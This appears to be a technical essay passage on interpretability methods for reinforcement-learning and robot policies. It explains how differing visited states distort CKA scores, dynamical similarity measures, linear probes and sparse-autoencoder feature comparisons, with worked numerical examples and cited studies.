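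In the Atari version, an active agent plays the game and learns from the results. A passive agent learns from the same batches of data in the same order and plays only when the experimenters test it. Both are deep Q-networks, which estimate how much reward will follow each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate.

The passive agents generally played much worse. Across 57 games, the active and passive networks disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. Both networks were trained and tested on the same states, which came from the active agent's play, so the disagreement must come from the initial weights and how training changed them, rather than from differences in visited states.

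The 75% figure probably exaggerates how differently the networks evaluate the game. Their estimates were usually similar for the action the active agent would take, but agreed less for the other actions. When several actions are about equally good, a tiny change in the estimates is enough to change which one ranks highest. The active agent also rarely tried actions it rated poorly, so the data contained little evidence about them, and each network extrapolated differently. An active agent that overestimates a poor action will eventually try it and learn from the result, but a passive agent can't test its estimates this way.

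Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation with a stricter version of the experiment, called the forked tandem. They trained one agent for part of the usual time and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to learn from the original's games. The copy therefore started out identical to the policy that generated its data. Even so, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the copy learned only to predict the rewards that the original went on to collect, so the main cause can't be errors that build up when a network learns from its own estimates.

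In the first of two further variations, both agents played, and the passive one learned from a mixture of its own data and the other agent's. The performance gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the data was its own, and disappeared when half was. The states a network visits itself during training therefore have a large effect on how well its policy works.

In the second experiment, the passive network reused the first layers of the active network and trained only the rest. It played better the more layers it shared, and matched the active agent when it trained only the last of the five layers. This suggests that at least part of the problem arises in the hidden layers, where interpretability researchers take their measurements. The evidence is indirect because the score measures how well the agent plays and is a poor guide to how similar the activations are.

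Ostrovski and colleagues also propose using tandem learning to compare the representations that different learning algorithms produce. The algorithms would learn from the same stream of data, so differences in behaviour could not affect the comparison. However, researchers would be comparing what the algorithms learn passively from another agent's experience, whereas in normal use each algorithm would learn from its own.

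The effect also appears outside Atari games and Q-networks. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3 on 31 tasks, including simulated walking and object manipulation. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and trains its policy on rollouts generated by that model. The tandem agents differed from the active ones only in their initial weights, and again they often did worse.

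Tandem agents also visited states that were rarer in the training data. In a simple maze, the active agent's final route passed through cells that appeared a median of 650 times in the training data. For the tandem agent, which had learned from the same data, the median was 37. Two policies trained on identical data can therefore visit different states when they run.

In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agents a world model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training, but the tandem agents still underperformed to varying degrees. DreamerV3's policy takes its input from the world model's internal state, so this setup resembles the earlier case of two policies with a shared encoder.

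Together, the Atari experiments show that a difference in either experience or initial weights can make networks diverge, even when the other is the same. They can't show which matters more, because the researchers used different learning algorithms and measured different things.

### What a network's own habits let it leave out

Policy confounding is one way experience can change what a network represents. In the earlier example, the agent always carries a key when it reaches location 6. Suppose an agent trained from a second seed learns a route that sometimes passes location 6 without the key. Its network has to keep track of the key, since the right action depends on whether the agent has it. The two networks could solve the task equally well but encode different variables because the agents learned different routes.

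An agent that sometimes takes random actions would occasionally arrive without the key, so it would have a reason to remember whether it has the key. The amount of exploration during training could therefore affect how similar two seeds become. A fixed set of demonstrations can have the same effect as a habit. If the operator always picks up the key first, every network that imitates the operator can take the same shortcut, and policy confounding would then make the networks more alike on the demonstrated states.

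As described earlier, experience can also affect how a network arranges overlapping features. Shi and colleagues give a formula for how often two RL runs end with the same arrangement in a small three-feature task. They take the task and its training dynamics from another paper, which they cite as Shi et al. (2026a).

The task has an unstable policy, which works like the top of a hill. Training carries a run that starts on one side of it towards one outcome, and a run that starts on the other side towards another. If q is the probability that a run starts below the unstable policy, two independent runs both start below it with probability q² and both start above it with probability (1 − q)². They end with the same arrangement with probability

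q² + (1 − q)²

Shi and colleagues say two networks have "the same arrangement" when the squared overlaps between feature directions are equal in both. If q is 0.9, two runs reach the same arrangement 82% of the time. If q is 0.5, they do so half the time, which is the lowest value the formula can give. Longer training doesn't raise this probability, because the formula already describes the limit of training. Replay, or training on stored experience from earlier in the run, can raise it to 1. The condition that guarantees this requires the task's base rewards to differ by more than 7/16.

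Nobody has measured q for a robot policy, and a large network may have many more than two possible outcomes. But even in this small task, a single pair of seeds can be misleading. At q = 0.5, the features of two trained networks may overlap in exactly the same way, but repeating the experiment with another pair may give a different result.

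## What happens to CKA when the two policies see different inputs?

CKA requires matching rows of the two activation matrices to come from the same input, but two policies running in closed loop see different inputs. At step 40, policy A's camera might show the gripper above the block while policy B's shows the arm still reaching. CKA will still return a score between 0 and 1, because the formula accepts any two matrices with the same number of rows.

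The obvious way to pair frames from two rollouts is by time step, matching frame 40 of one with frame 40 of the other. CKA then measures how closely the two networks' activations rise and fall together over time, which depends partly on the networks and partly on what the two arms were doing at each step. Identical networks can therefore score near 0, and very different ones near 1.

### Why the order of the rows matters

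Linear CKA treats each network's similarity table as one long list of numbers, as *SOTAlign* (2026) sets out, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. It therefore multiplies network A's entry for frames 3 and 17 by network B's entry for the same frame numbers. If B's frame 17 shows a different situation from A's, CKA compares two unrelated pairs of frames.

In the earlier example of three frames (far, near, grip), a one-neuron network with centred activations −1, 0, 1 has a CKA of 1 with a copy of itself. If the copy sees the frames in the order near, far, grip, its activations are 0, −1, 1 and CKA falls to 0.25. Of the six possible orders, two give 1 and four give 0.25, so a random order gives 0.5 on average.

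Shuffling the rows of both matrices in the same way leaves the CKA score unchanged. Time therefore only determines which rows are paired, and the order of events within a rollout doesn't affect the score.

### One encoder on two trajectories

Now let two copies of the same network run on two different rollouts. Each has one neuron, whose activation is proportional to the height of the gripper. If x_t and y_t are the centred activations at step t, CKA reduces to

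CKA = (Σ_t x_t y_t)² / (Σ_t x_t² · Σ_t y_t²) = ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the two signals. If the heights of the two grippers correlate at 0.3, the score is 0.09. The copies would score 1 on shared inputs, but a reader who saw only the 0.09 would probably conclude that the networks had little in common.

Adding neurons doesn't necessarily help. Suppose neuron i has variance v_i in both rollouts, correlates at ρ_i with its counterpart and is uncorrelated with all the others. Then

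CKA = Σ_i v_i² ρ_i² / Σ_i v_i²

If every ρ_i is 0.3, the score is still 0.09. If they differ, the neurons that vary most have the most influence.

CKA squares the correlation, so it also ignores the sign. If one arm moves left whenever the other moves right, a neuron that tracks sideways position has ρ = −1 across the two rollouts, and the score is 1 even though the arms are in different places at almost every step.

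The frozen SmolVLA policies in Cowling's experiment suggest another way CKA could be low. If an arm stays in its starting pose throughout two rollouts, the activations barely change, so subtracting their mean leaves mostly variation from sensor noise. CKA ignores overall scale, so this variation counts as much as a large signal would. The noise is unrelated between rollouts, so two copies of one network could score close to 0 even though the arm is in the same state in both.

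### Different networks in step with each other

A walking robot repeats the same movement with every stride, so many of its sensor readings rise and fall at the same rate. Suppose a neuron in one network follows the hip angle and a neuron in another follows the pressure under the foot. If the two robots walk in step and these signals correlate at 0.9, the networks' CKA is 0.81. That is nine times the score of the identical networks above, even though these two networks track different quantities.

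A network may also have two neurons that follow the stride a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. A delay between the robots then only rotates the activations, which doesn't change CKA. If the activations are pure sine waves, any two such networks score 1 as long as their robots take the same number of strides. But if one robot takes 10 strides while the other takes 11, the waves are uncorrelated over the whole rollout and the score is 0, even if both robots run the same network.

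The choice of inputs can hide a real difference between networks. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of simulated recurrent network, whose state carries over from one step to the next. Each kind accumulates evidence for a decision in a different way. The researchers tuned the inputs to two of them so that their average trajectories were indistinguishable from those of the third. Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of activations onto another and measures the remaining distance, could not easily tell the three kinds apart. CKA on the same averages would have the same problem, since matching trajectories produce matching tables. Because the inputs were adversarial, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

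Manipulation tasks have phases. Two arms that pick up a block both begin by reaching and end by lifting, so frames with the same step number often show similar situations. CKA scores can be almost as high for similar pairs as for correct ones. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) tested this by comparing models of different kinds of data, using CKA with a Gaussian kernel. The score was 0.719 with the correct partners, 0.013 with random ones, and 0.659 with partners that were all wrong but similar to the correct ones. The similar partners therefore preserved 91.5% of the gap between the correct and random scores. Their score was also higher than the average when 80% of the pairs were correct and the rest random, which was true for linear CKA too. A high score between two arms paired by time step may therefore show only that both networks distinguish reaching from lifting, as almost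 any network that can do the task would.

A few frames with extreme activations can have a large effect on the CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* that the score can sometimes change greatly without much change in what the network does. Rollouts can produce a similar effect unintentionally, because many of them start from the same pose. For example, if a neuron's activations have mean 0 and variance 1 in each of two 500-frame rollouts and are uncorrelated between them, the score is 0. Setting the activations to 10 in the first five frames of both rollouts raises the score to 0.25, although it changes only 1% of the frames.

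### A control in ProcGen

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, a September 2026 preprint by independent researcher Abhisek Keshari, measured the effect of time steps in trained agents. ProcGen is a collection of video games that generate their levels automatically. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game. To see whether an agent's encoder (the part of the network that processes the image) treated new levels differently, Keshari ran 1,024 frames from the training levels and 1,024 from other levels through the same encoder and compared the two sets.

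None of these rows had a valid partner, but the CKA scores were still far above chance. In the game fruitbot, one type of encoder scored 0.144, compared with 0.023 after Keshari shuffled the rows on one side. Across the encoders and games in this analysis, the unshuffled scores averaged between 13 and 86 standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

To find out why, Keshari repeated the comparison with 512 frames per side and varied two things: whether the second set of frames came from new levels, and whether the rows had matching time steps. The fruitbot scores, averaged over three seeds, were:

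| Frames compared | Time steps matched | One side shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels with new levels | 0.259 | 0.040 |
| Training levels with training levels | 0.251 | 0.039 |

The two rows of the table are almost the same, but they should differ if the score measured how the encoder responds to new levels. Shuffling cuts the score to less than a sixth of its original value. The original comparison therefore mostly measured the timing of the episodes. Frames from the same moment of two episodes presumably have something in common whichever levels they come from, though the experiment doesn't show what.

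A significance test wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Shuffling breaks every relationship between the rows, including their common timing, so a score above the shuffled baseline shows that the rows are related in some way but not that they come from the same input. In another game, heist, the score changed by a factor of 4.6 or 6.3, depending on the encoder, when Keshari changed only how the frames were collected.

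This evidence is limited to one preprint, which compares sets of levels within a single encoder, not two seeds. But comparing two seeds on their own rollouts would pair frames in the same way, so timing could raise that score too. The second row of the table suggests a check. Before comparing policies A and B, a researcher could compare two sets of A's rollouts, matched by time step. If A scores 0.25 against itself, a score of 0.25 against B is no evidence that the networks differ.

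### The score for randomly paired rows

The shuffled scores in the table are above zero, and a formula predicts roughly how high they should be. If the rows of one matrix are in random order, the expected score is

E[CKA] = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

Shi and colleagues describe this as a classical result for the RV coefficient, an older statistic that is the same as linear CKA. PR is the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the activations vary along:

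PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

Here λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. PR is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and k if it is spread evenly over k directions. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, PR is 6² / 18 = 2. In the three-frame example, each network has one neuron, so both participation ratios are 1 and the formula gives 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. This matches the average over the six possible orders.

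Keshari reports a participation ratio of 22.6 for the fruitbot encoder that scored 0.144. Using this value for both sets of 1,024 frames gives 22.6/1,023 ≈ 0.022, close to the 0.023 from shuffling. A second type of encoder had a participation ratio of 7.4, so the formula gives 0.007.

This difference in baselines can look like a difference between encoders. The first encoder's raw score was 3.44 times the second's. When Keshari divided each score by its own baseline, the ratio fell to 1.14, and the second encoder scored higher in one of the three seeds.

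The baseline can be much higher in layers whose activations vary along many directions. With 1,000 frames and a participation ratio of 200 in both layers, unrelated rows would score 0.20 on average. Some studies calculate CKA for every pair of layers and report the highest value. If the rows are badly paired, this method would tend to select the layers with the highest participation ratios, whether or not they compute anything similar.

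A corrected version called debiased CKA has an expected score of 0 for random pairs. Shi and colleagues also give its typical deviation from 0, √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is about 0.0014 for 1,024 frames. This correction removes the baseline but not the effect of timing, because frames paired by time step aren't random pairs. Recording more frames also lowers the random baseline, but two identical encoders whose signals correlate at 0.3 will still score 0.09.

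### Comparing clouds of activations

Some methods avoid pairing. The simplest ignore the order of the frames and treat each policy's activations as a cloud of points. A researcher can then compare the clouds by total variation distance or maximum mean discrepancy, as the Atari researchers did with visited frames. If the networks were trained separately, the researcher must first map their activations into a common space, for example by rotating them.

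The clouds still depend on the visited states. If two policies share an encoder, the total variation distance between their clouds can't exceed the distance between their visitation distributions. The two distances are equal if the encoder gives every state a different activation vector. The visitation distributions of the block-lifting policies A and B were 0.2 apart, so a shared encoder could produce clouds that are also 0.2 apart.

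Neurons that respond to different things can also look identical. Policy A spends 40% of its steps reaching, and policy B spends 40% of its steps lifting. If a neuron in network A is on only during reaching and a neuron in network B is on only during lifting, their activations have the same distribution, so the distance between them is 0.

*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) takes time into account by measuring the distance between whole noisy trajectories. This distance can distinguish systems whose average trajectories are the same. But if the inputs affect the trajectories, they also affect the distance.

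### Comparing how the activations change

Ostrow and colleagues proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the rules by which two networks' states change over time. For each network, the researcher joins every activation vector to several earlier ones and compresses the result to a short vector v_t. The next step is to find the matrix A that best predicts v_{t+1} as A·v_t. The distance between networks X and Y is then

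DSA(X, Y) = min_C ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over rotations and reflections. Adding earlier activations helps a linear rule to approximate a nonlinear system. DSA never matches a row from one network with a row from the other, and the networks can have different numbers of rollouts of different lengths.

Ostrow and colleagues found that DSA could separate the three kinds of decision network that Procrustes analysis could not. They also trained 240 recurrent networks on a memory task. Procrustes analysis grouped these networks by architecture, but DSA found almost no difference between them. This was correct, because earlier work had shown that the networks solve the task with equivalent dynamics. However, they ran all the networks on the same 64 input sequences, so we can't tell from this test what happens when the inputs differ.

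Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues compared simulated trajectories with the same underlying dynamics but different noise in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (2024). Reducing the noise changed the DSA score by 0.017 and the CKA score by 0.045. They call DSA's advantage on these simple systems very slight. Of the methods they tested, DSA also gave the scores furthest from zero for systems with the same dynamics, so comparing A with itself would be useful here too.

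Different inputs can make DSA misleading even when the networks are identical. Consider a one-neuron network whose state follows

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t

where u_t is the input. If the input is unrelated from one step to the next, a regression of each state on the previous one gives the correct coefficient of 0.5. If the input changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, the same regression gives about 0.97. An arm that moves smoothly could therefore make its network appear to have a longer memory than an identical network in a jerky arm. Adding earlier activations would improve the prediction, but the fitted rule would still include the rhythm of the input. *BRAID* (2025) warns that researchers can make the same mistake with brain recordings, by treating the dynamics of external inputs as the brain's own.

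### Separating the input from the network

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, deal with this problem by including the input in the fitted rule:

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t

Here A describes how the network's state develops by itself and B describes how it responds to input, so researchers can compare each separately. In simulations where the correct answer was known, this separate comparison grouped networks with the same A much more clearly than plain DSA did. In one example, it scored 0.94 on a measure of group separation where 1 is perfect, while plain DSA scored 0.6.

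The closed loop can make A and B impossible to separate. Suppose a policy's actions always lead to the input u_t = −0.2x_t. A network with A = 0.9 and B = 1 and a network with A = 0.5 and B = −1 then both follow x_{t+1} = 0.7x_t. Their rollouts look the same, although they would respond in opposite ways to an unexpected input. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that separating A and B can be difficult or intractable when the input is a linear function of the state, though they point to methods designed for closed-loop systems. Random events in the environment also help, because they produce inputs that the state doesn't determine.

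How the input is defined can reintroduce the problem. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) includes the agent's previous action in the input u_t, along with the current observation and the previous reward. If the agent chose that action based on its network's earlier state, part of u_t comes from the network itself.

Huang and colleagues also applied InputDSA to RL agents trained to fly towards the source of a smell in turbulent air. They compared the five best of 15 agents, which found the source in 20% to 65% of attempts, with five that never found it. The successful agents responded to input in similar ways, while the unsuccessful ones differed more from one another and from the successful group. In the successful agents, the input also affected more dimensions of the network's state. These results may reflect a real difference between the networks,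 but some of the difference could come from where the agents flew, because an agent that loses the smell receives little odour to respond to, which makes its B harder to estimate.

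## What happens to probes and feature dictionaries?

A researcher can fit a linear probe or an SAE to one network at a time, so neither tool requires matching frames from two rollouts, as CKA does. But both learn only from the states in their training data. If each policy supplies its own data, two copies of the same network can get different probe scores and features.

### One encoder, two R² values

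Suppose one neuron encodes the block's position y along the table as

a = y + n

where a is the activation and n is random noise with variance 0.1. The best linear probe for y then has

R² = v / (v + 0.1)

where v is the variance of the block's position over the recorded frames. If the block's position varies widely, with v = 1, R² is 0.91. If the block stays in nearly the same place, with v = 0.05, R² is 0.33. The neuron and its noise are the same in both cases.

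R² compares the probe's error with the error from always guessing the mean position. When the block barely moves, that guess is already accurate, so R² falls even though the probe's mean squared error is lower in the second case (0.033 instead of 0.091). Statisticians call this range restriction.

The experimenter chooses where the block starts, but the policy affects how far it moves. A policy that carries the block across the table produces a wide range of positions, while one that freezes, like some of Cowling's SmolVLA policies, leaves the block where it started. For the same probe error, R² is higher when the positions vary more, so a higher R² for the first policy doesn't necessarily mean that its network represents the block better. Reporting the probe's error in centimetres and the variance of the position would show whether the difference in R² comes from the probe's accuracy or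 the range of positions.

Range restriction makes some published R² values hard to compare. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes to predict episode length for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, the mean R² was 0.988 for the suite about spatial relations and 0.780 for the suite of longer tasks. The network may represent progress better in the spatial tasks, or episode lengths may vary more there relative to the noise.

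Their comparison of two parts of SmolVLA avoids this problem because both parts process the same rollouts. They divided each probe's R² for the robot's state by an oracle's R² and got 0.58 for the part that generates actions and 0.13 for the vision-language part. A difference in visited states can't explain this gap.

### Correlations that come from the policy

While the arm lifts the block, the block and the gripper are in almost the same place. A probe for the block's position can then score well by reading the gripper's position, which is easier to decode from π0.

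Suppose a network encodes the gripper's position and nothing about the block. The gripper's and block's positions are equal during lifting and unrelated at all other times, with the same mean and variance throughout. If lifting takes up a fraction q of the steps, the correlation between the positions is q, and the best probe for the block's position has R² = q². The probe would score 0.04 on Policy A from earlier, which lifts for 0.2 of its steps, and 0.16 on Policy B, which lifts for 0.4. On a policy that grasped early and carried the block for 0.9 of its steps, it would score 0.81, which many readers would take as good evidence that the network tracks the block.

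One way to detect this is to fit a second probe that predicts the block's position from the gripper's true position alone. If the probe on the network's activations is no more accurate, it gives no evidence that the network represents the block. Another way is to use only frames from before the grasp.

A policy's movements can also reveal its goal. All ten tasks in LIBERO's goal suite take place in the same scene. Grant and colleagues identified the task from π0.5's activations with up to 76.4% accuracy using its vision-language part and up to 66.4% using its action part. But during a rollout the arm is already moving toward its goal, so some of this accuracy may come from the arm's position. The task would be easier to identify in a policy that takes a different route to each goal than in one whose routes separate only at the end.

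Some correlations come from the training data and affect every policy trained on it. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual location vary together in every feature a VLA learns. They separated the two by injecting activations into running policies.

### Training a probe on one policy's states and testing it on another's

A researcher can look for both problems by running network A on recordings from both policies, then training and testing probes on every combination. With the neuron described above, a variance of 1 on A's states and 0.05 on B's, and the same mean position on both, the results would be:

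| Probe trained on | R² on A's states (squared error) | R² on B's states (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| A's states | 0.91 (0.091) | −0.66 (0.083) |
| B's states | 0.54 (0.456) | 0.33 (0.033) |

The diagonal cells show how well a linear probe reads the position when it is trained and tested on states from the same policy. The other two cells show whether a probe trained on one policy's states still works on the other's.

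The probe trained on A's states has a slightly lower squared error on B's states than on A's, so its score of −0.66 comes entirely from the narrow range of positions in B's states and doesn't indicate a failure to transfer. The probe trained on B's states does transfer poorly. Most of the variation in its training data was noise, so it learned to multiply the activation by only 0.33, compared with 0.91 for the probe trained on A's states. This makes its squared error on A's states five times as large.

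The grid looks different if the network encodes only the gripper's position. Suppose all of A's frames come from lifting and all of B's from before the grasp. A probe trained on A's states has an R² of 1 on A's states and −1 on B's. A probe trained on B's states scores 0 on both. The 0 on B's own states is the most useful of the four scores, because it shows that even a probe trained on those states can't recover the block's position from them. If that probe had worked, the position would have been available in B's states in a form that A's probe couldn't decode.

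To compare the two networks, the researcher would make a second grid for network B and compare matching cells. Matching cells use the same training and test states, so the difference between their R² values comes from the representations. A probe trained on network A would usually fail if applied directly to network B's activations, because the two networks' neurons have no common order, although Ruiz and colleagues transferred probes between checkpoints of π0.

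### How an SAE divides its features among states

An SAE minimises its average loss over a large set of recorded activations. If these come from a policy's own rollouts, each state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it:

average loss = Σ_s d_π(s) · L(s)

where L(s) is the SAE's loss in state s. If a new feature lowers the loss by b in states that make up a share p of the frames, it lowers the average by p × b. When the number of features is limited, training therefore tends to favour features for states that are common, hard to reconstruct without them, or both.

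Suppose an SAE has room for one more feature. It could learn "block in the grip", which would lower the loss by 5 in each lifting frame, or whether the gripper is hovering to the left or right of the block, which would lower the loss by 2 in each hovering frame. Policy A lifts for 0.2 of its steps and hovers for 0.3, so the grip feature would lower the average loss per step by 1.0 and the left-right feature by 0.6. Policy D usually misses the block, so it lifts for 0.05 of its steps and hovers for 0.45. On its data, the grip feature would lower the average loss by 0.25 and the left-right feature by 0.9.

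The SAE trained on A's rollouts learns "block in the grip", and the one trained on D's learns the two kinds of hovering. If the researcher then compared the dictionaries, each would have a feature with no match in the other, even if the two networks were identical. If a policy never lifts the block, its SAE never receives an activation recorded with the block lifted, regardless of how the network would have responded to that state.

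Limited dictionary size can't fully explain why SAEs miss rare states, because many dictionaries have plenty of unused features. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on OpenVLA. At layer 16, only 3.1% of the features, or about 1,000, were ever active. SAEs may also miss rare states because those states appear in few training batches, which gives the SAE few chances to learn them.

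Continuous quantities also make feature dictionaries hard to compare. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows that SAEs tend to divide a quantity such as the gripper's position into sections and give each section its own feature. If policy A works on the left side of the table and policy B on the right, their dictionaries may cover different sections of the same representation. Features in one dictionary would then have no match in the other, even though both networks encode position the same way.

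Grant and colleagues tested how well a dictionary trained in one environment works in another, using X-VLA, a VLA built to control different types of robot. At the first layer, a dictionary trained on LIBERO activations reconstructed other LIBERO activations with an R² of 0.99. On activations from WidowX, a different robot arm in another simulator, R² fell to 0.34, and by the middle layers it was 0 or lower. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations from its own environment almost perfectly and still be useless in another. This was a much bigger change than swapping one seed for another, since the robot and the scenery both differed, and the fine-tuned weights may have differed too.

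### Where VLA studies got their activations

Most of the VLA dictionary studies cited here trained their SAEs on the policies' own rollouts. One of them, *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), recorded activations throughout each rollout and labelled them by outcome.

| Study | Source of the activations |
|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Each model's own successful rollouts, with 500,000 activations per SAE |
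| Jin and colleagues | Each policy's own rollouts, 50 per task, with a separate SAE for each suite and layer |
| Ahmed and colleagues | The policy's own recorded episodes, both successes and failures |
| *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning* | The policy's own rollouts, both successes and failures |
| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* | About 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes, apparently recorded data |

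These choices suited the studies' aims. The alarm that Ahmed and colleagues built, for example, only had to work on the states its own policy visits. The choices become a problem when someone compares the resulting dictionaries across policies. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* is the exception in the table. It compares several kinds of dictionary, all trained on the same activations, so differences between them can't come from the data.

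Using only successful rollouts further changes which states are in the data, and by different amounts for different policies. In Grant and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95.4% of its episodes and SmolVLA in 67.3%, so keeping only the successes would discard about 5% of OpenVLA-OFT's rollouts and about 33% of SmolVLA's.

Rare states can also drop out of the analysis after the SAE has been trained. Jin and colleagues scored features by their activity around recurring events, such as a grasp, and dropped any event that occurred in fewer than half of a task's episodes. If policy A retried a missed grasp in 40% of its episodes and policy B did so in 60%, only B's features would get a score for retrying. Ahmed and colleagues named a feature only if it had been active a minimum number of times, so a feature for a rare state may never get a name.

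### Two ways to match features

Researchers can match features from two SAEs by direction or by when they are active. Matching by direction means comparing the vectors that the SAEs use to reconstruct activations, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. This comparison needs no inputs, but it only makes sense if both SAEs describe the same activation space, as when both are trained on one network. For separately trained policies, researchers first need a map between the activation spaces, and fitting that map normally requires activations from both networks on the same inputs.

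Matching features by co-activation doesn't require the map. The researcher matches a feature in network A with a feature in network B if both activate on the same inputs. This method needs paired inputs for the same reason CKA does.

When the frames come from each policy's own rollout, a researcher can match features that represent different phases of the task. In a ten-step rollout of the block-lifting policies, A reaches for four steps, hovers for three, closes the gripper at step 8 and lifts in the last two. B also reaches for four steps, but then hovers for one, closes at step 6 and lifts in the last four. If each network has one feature for each phase and the researcher pairs the frames by time step, A's "closing" feature has a correlation of −0.11 with B's "closing" feature and 0.41 with B's "lifting" feature, so the researcher would match closing with lifting.

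A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two networks at once. It describes both networks' activations with a single list of feature strengths, f, and minimises

‖x_A(s) − D_A f(s)‖² + ‖x_B(s) − D_B f(s)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(s)

Here x_A(s) and x_B(s) are the activations of networks A and B on the same input s, and D_A and D_B contain the feature directions in A and B, respectively. Feature i in A automatically corresponds to feature i in B, so no matching is needed afterwards.

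Pairing frames by time step would introduce the same error into the crosscoder's training. At step 8, A is closing its gripper and B is lifting. A single feature could lower the loss by combining A's direction for closing with B's direction for lifting. The researcher might then report this feature as a concept that both networks share, although it reflects only the timing of these two rollouts.

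Grant and colleagues mention two related methods, Universal Sparse Autoencoders and SPARC, which train one dictionary across several models. They align features by sharing an encoder or by limiting the number of active features across all the models together. Both assume that the models are representing the same thing. Image models can easily be given the same photograph, but two policies running in closed loop don't produce matching inputs. Even with common inputs, a joint dictionary will favour states that appear often in them.

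### How much two SAEs disagree anyway

A feature can also lack a partner because SAE training is partly random. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same language model activations, in the same order, but with different random seeds. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder vectors. On Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per dictionary, only 42% were shared. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

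Suppose the dictionaries of two policies, A and B, shared 35% of their features, while two SAEs trained on policy A alone shared only 42%. Most of the disagreement between the two policies' dictionaries would then have appeared even if A and B were identical and had visited the same states, so the low overlap would not show a large difference between the networks.

The baseline varies widely between setups. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and found that a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match across seeds in dictionaries of 512 features, but only 54.5% did in dictionaries of 32,768. The baseline also depends on the matching rule. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability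 in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature stable only if it has a match in every other seed, and leaves out features that match in some seeds but not in others. A baseline for two policies therefore needs the same dictionary size and matching rule as the comparison.

Shared initialisation can make SAEs look much more reproducible. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), SAEs for the vision-language model PaliGemma 2 had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93 across two seeds. More than 99.5% of the features had their best match at the same position in the other dictionary. Independent random initialisation would have put matching features in different positions, so the two runs presumably started from the same dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of another type, archetypal SAEs, to shared initialisation. If the SAEs for two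 policies start from the same dictionary, some of their agreement may also come from the initialisation.

Rare features are the least likely to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18% of words and word fragments on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the same pattern. But Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared features that were active more often than the shared ones. If the pattern holds for robots, a match would be less likely for a rarely visited state. The SAE may not learn a feature for that state, and if it does, another seed may produce a different one.

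Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs span much the same lower-dimensional space, which each SAE divides differently. They also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several SAEs and keeping those most likely to reappear. Doing this for each policy before comparing policies would remove some of the differences caused by SAE seeds. It wouldn't restore features for states that one of the policies never visited.

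All of these feature-level baselines come from language or vision-language models. Jin and colleagues report that their VLA dictionaries trained from different SAE seeds reconstruct activations and preserve the robot's success rate about equally well. But two dictionaries can do both equally well with different features.

There is also an argument for keeping each model's own data. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho et al., who found that SAEs agree more across seeds when trained on text the model generated. Other text can contain material unfamiliar to the model. A policy's own rollouts may have a similar advantage over another policy's recordings, so training both policies' dictionaries on the same recordings could make at least one less reliable.

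### How time spent in a state affects a feature's score

An SAE produces thousands of features, so researchers rank them to decide which to study. Grant and colleagues score a feature f for a concept such as "open" or "bowl" by

score_f = d_f × freq_f

Here d_f is Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size. It is the difference in the feature's mean activation between episodes with and without the concept, divided by the standard deviation. The other factor, freq_f, is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 most active.

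Each episode contributes only its maximum activation to the effect size d_f, so d_f doesn't depend on how long the feature stays on. The feature's score does, because it multiplies d_f by freq_f, the fraction of samples in which the feature is on. Suppose a sample is one frame, and policies A and B both have a feature with an effect size of 2 that is on whenever the gripper hovers. If the gripper hovers in 30% of A's frames and 10% of B's, the feature scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 in A and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in B, even if the two networks are identical.

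The ranking of the features can also change. Suppose both networks also have a feature that is on in half of all frames and has an effect size of 0.5, giving it a score of 0.25. This feature ranks below the hovering feature in A but above it in B. A researcher who studied only the top feature in each network would conclude that the two networks represent the concept differently.

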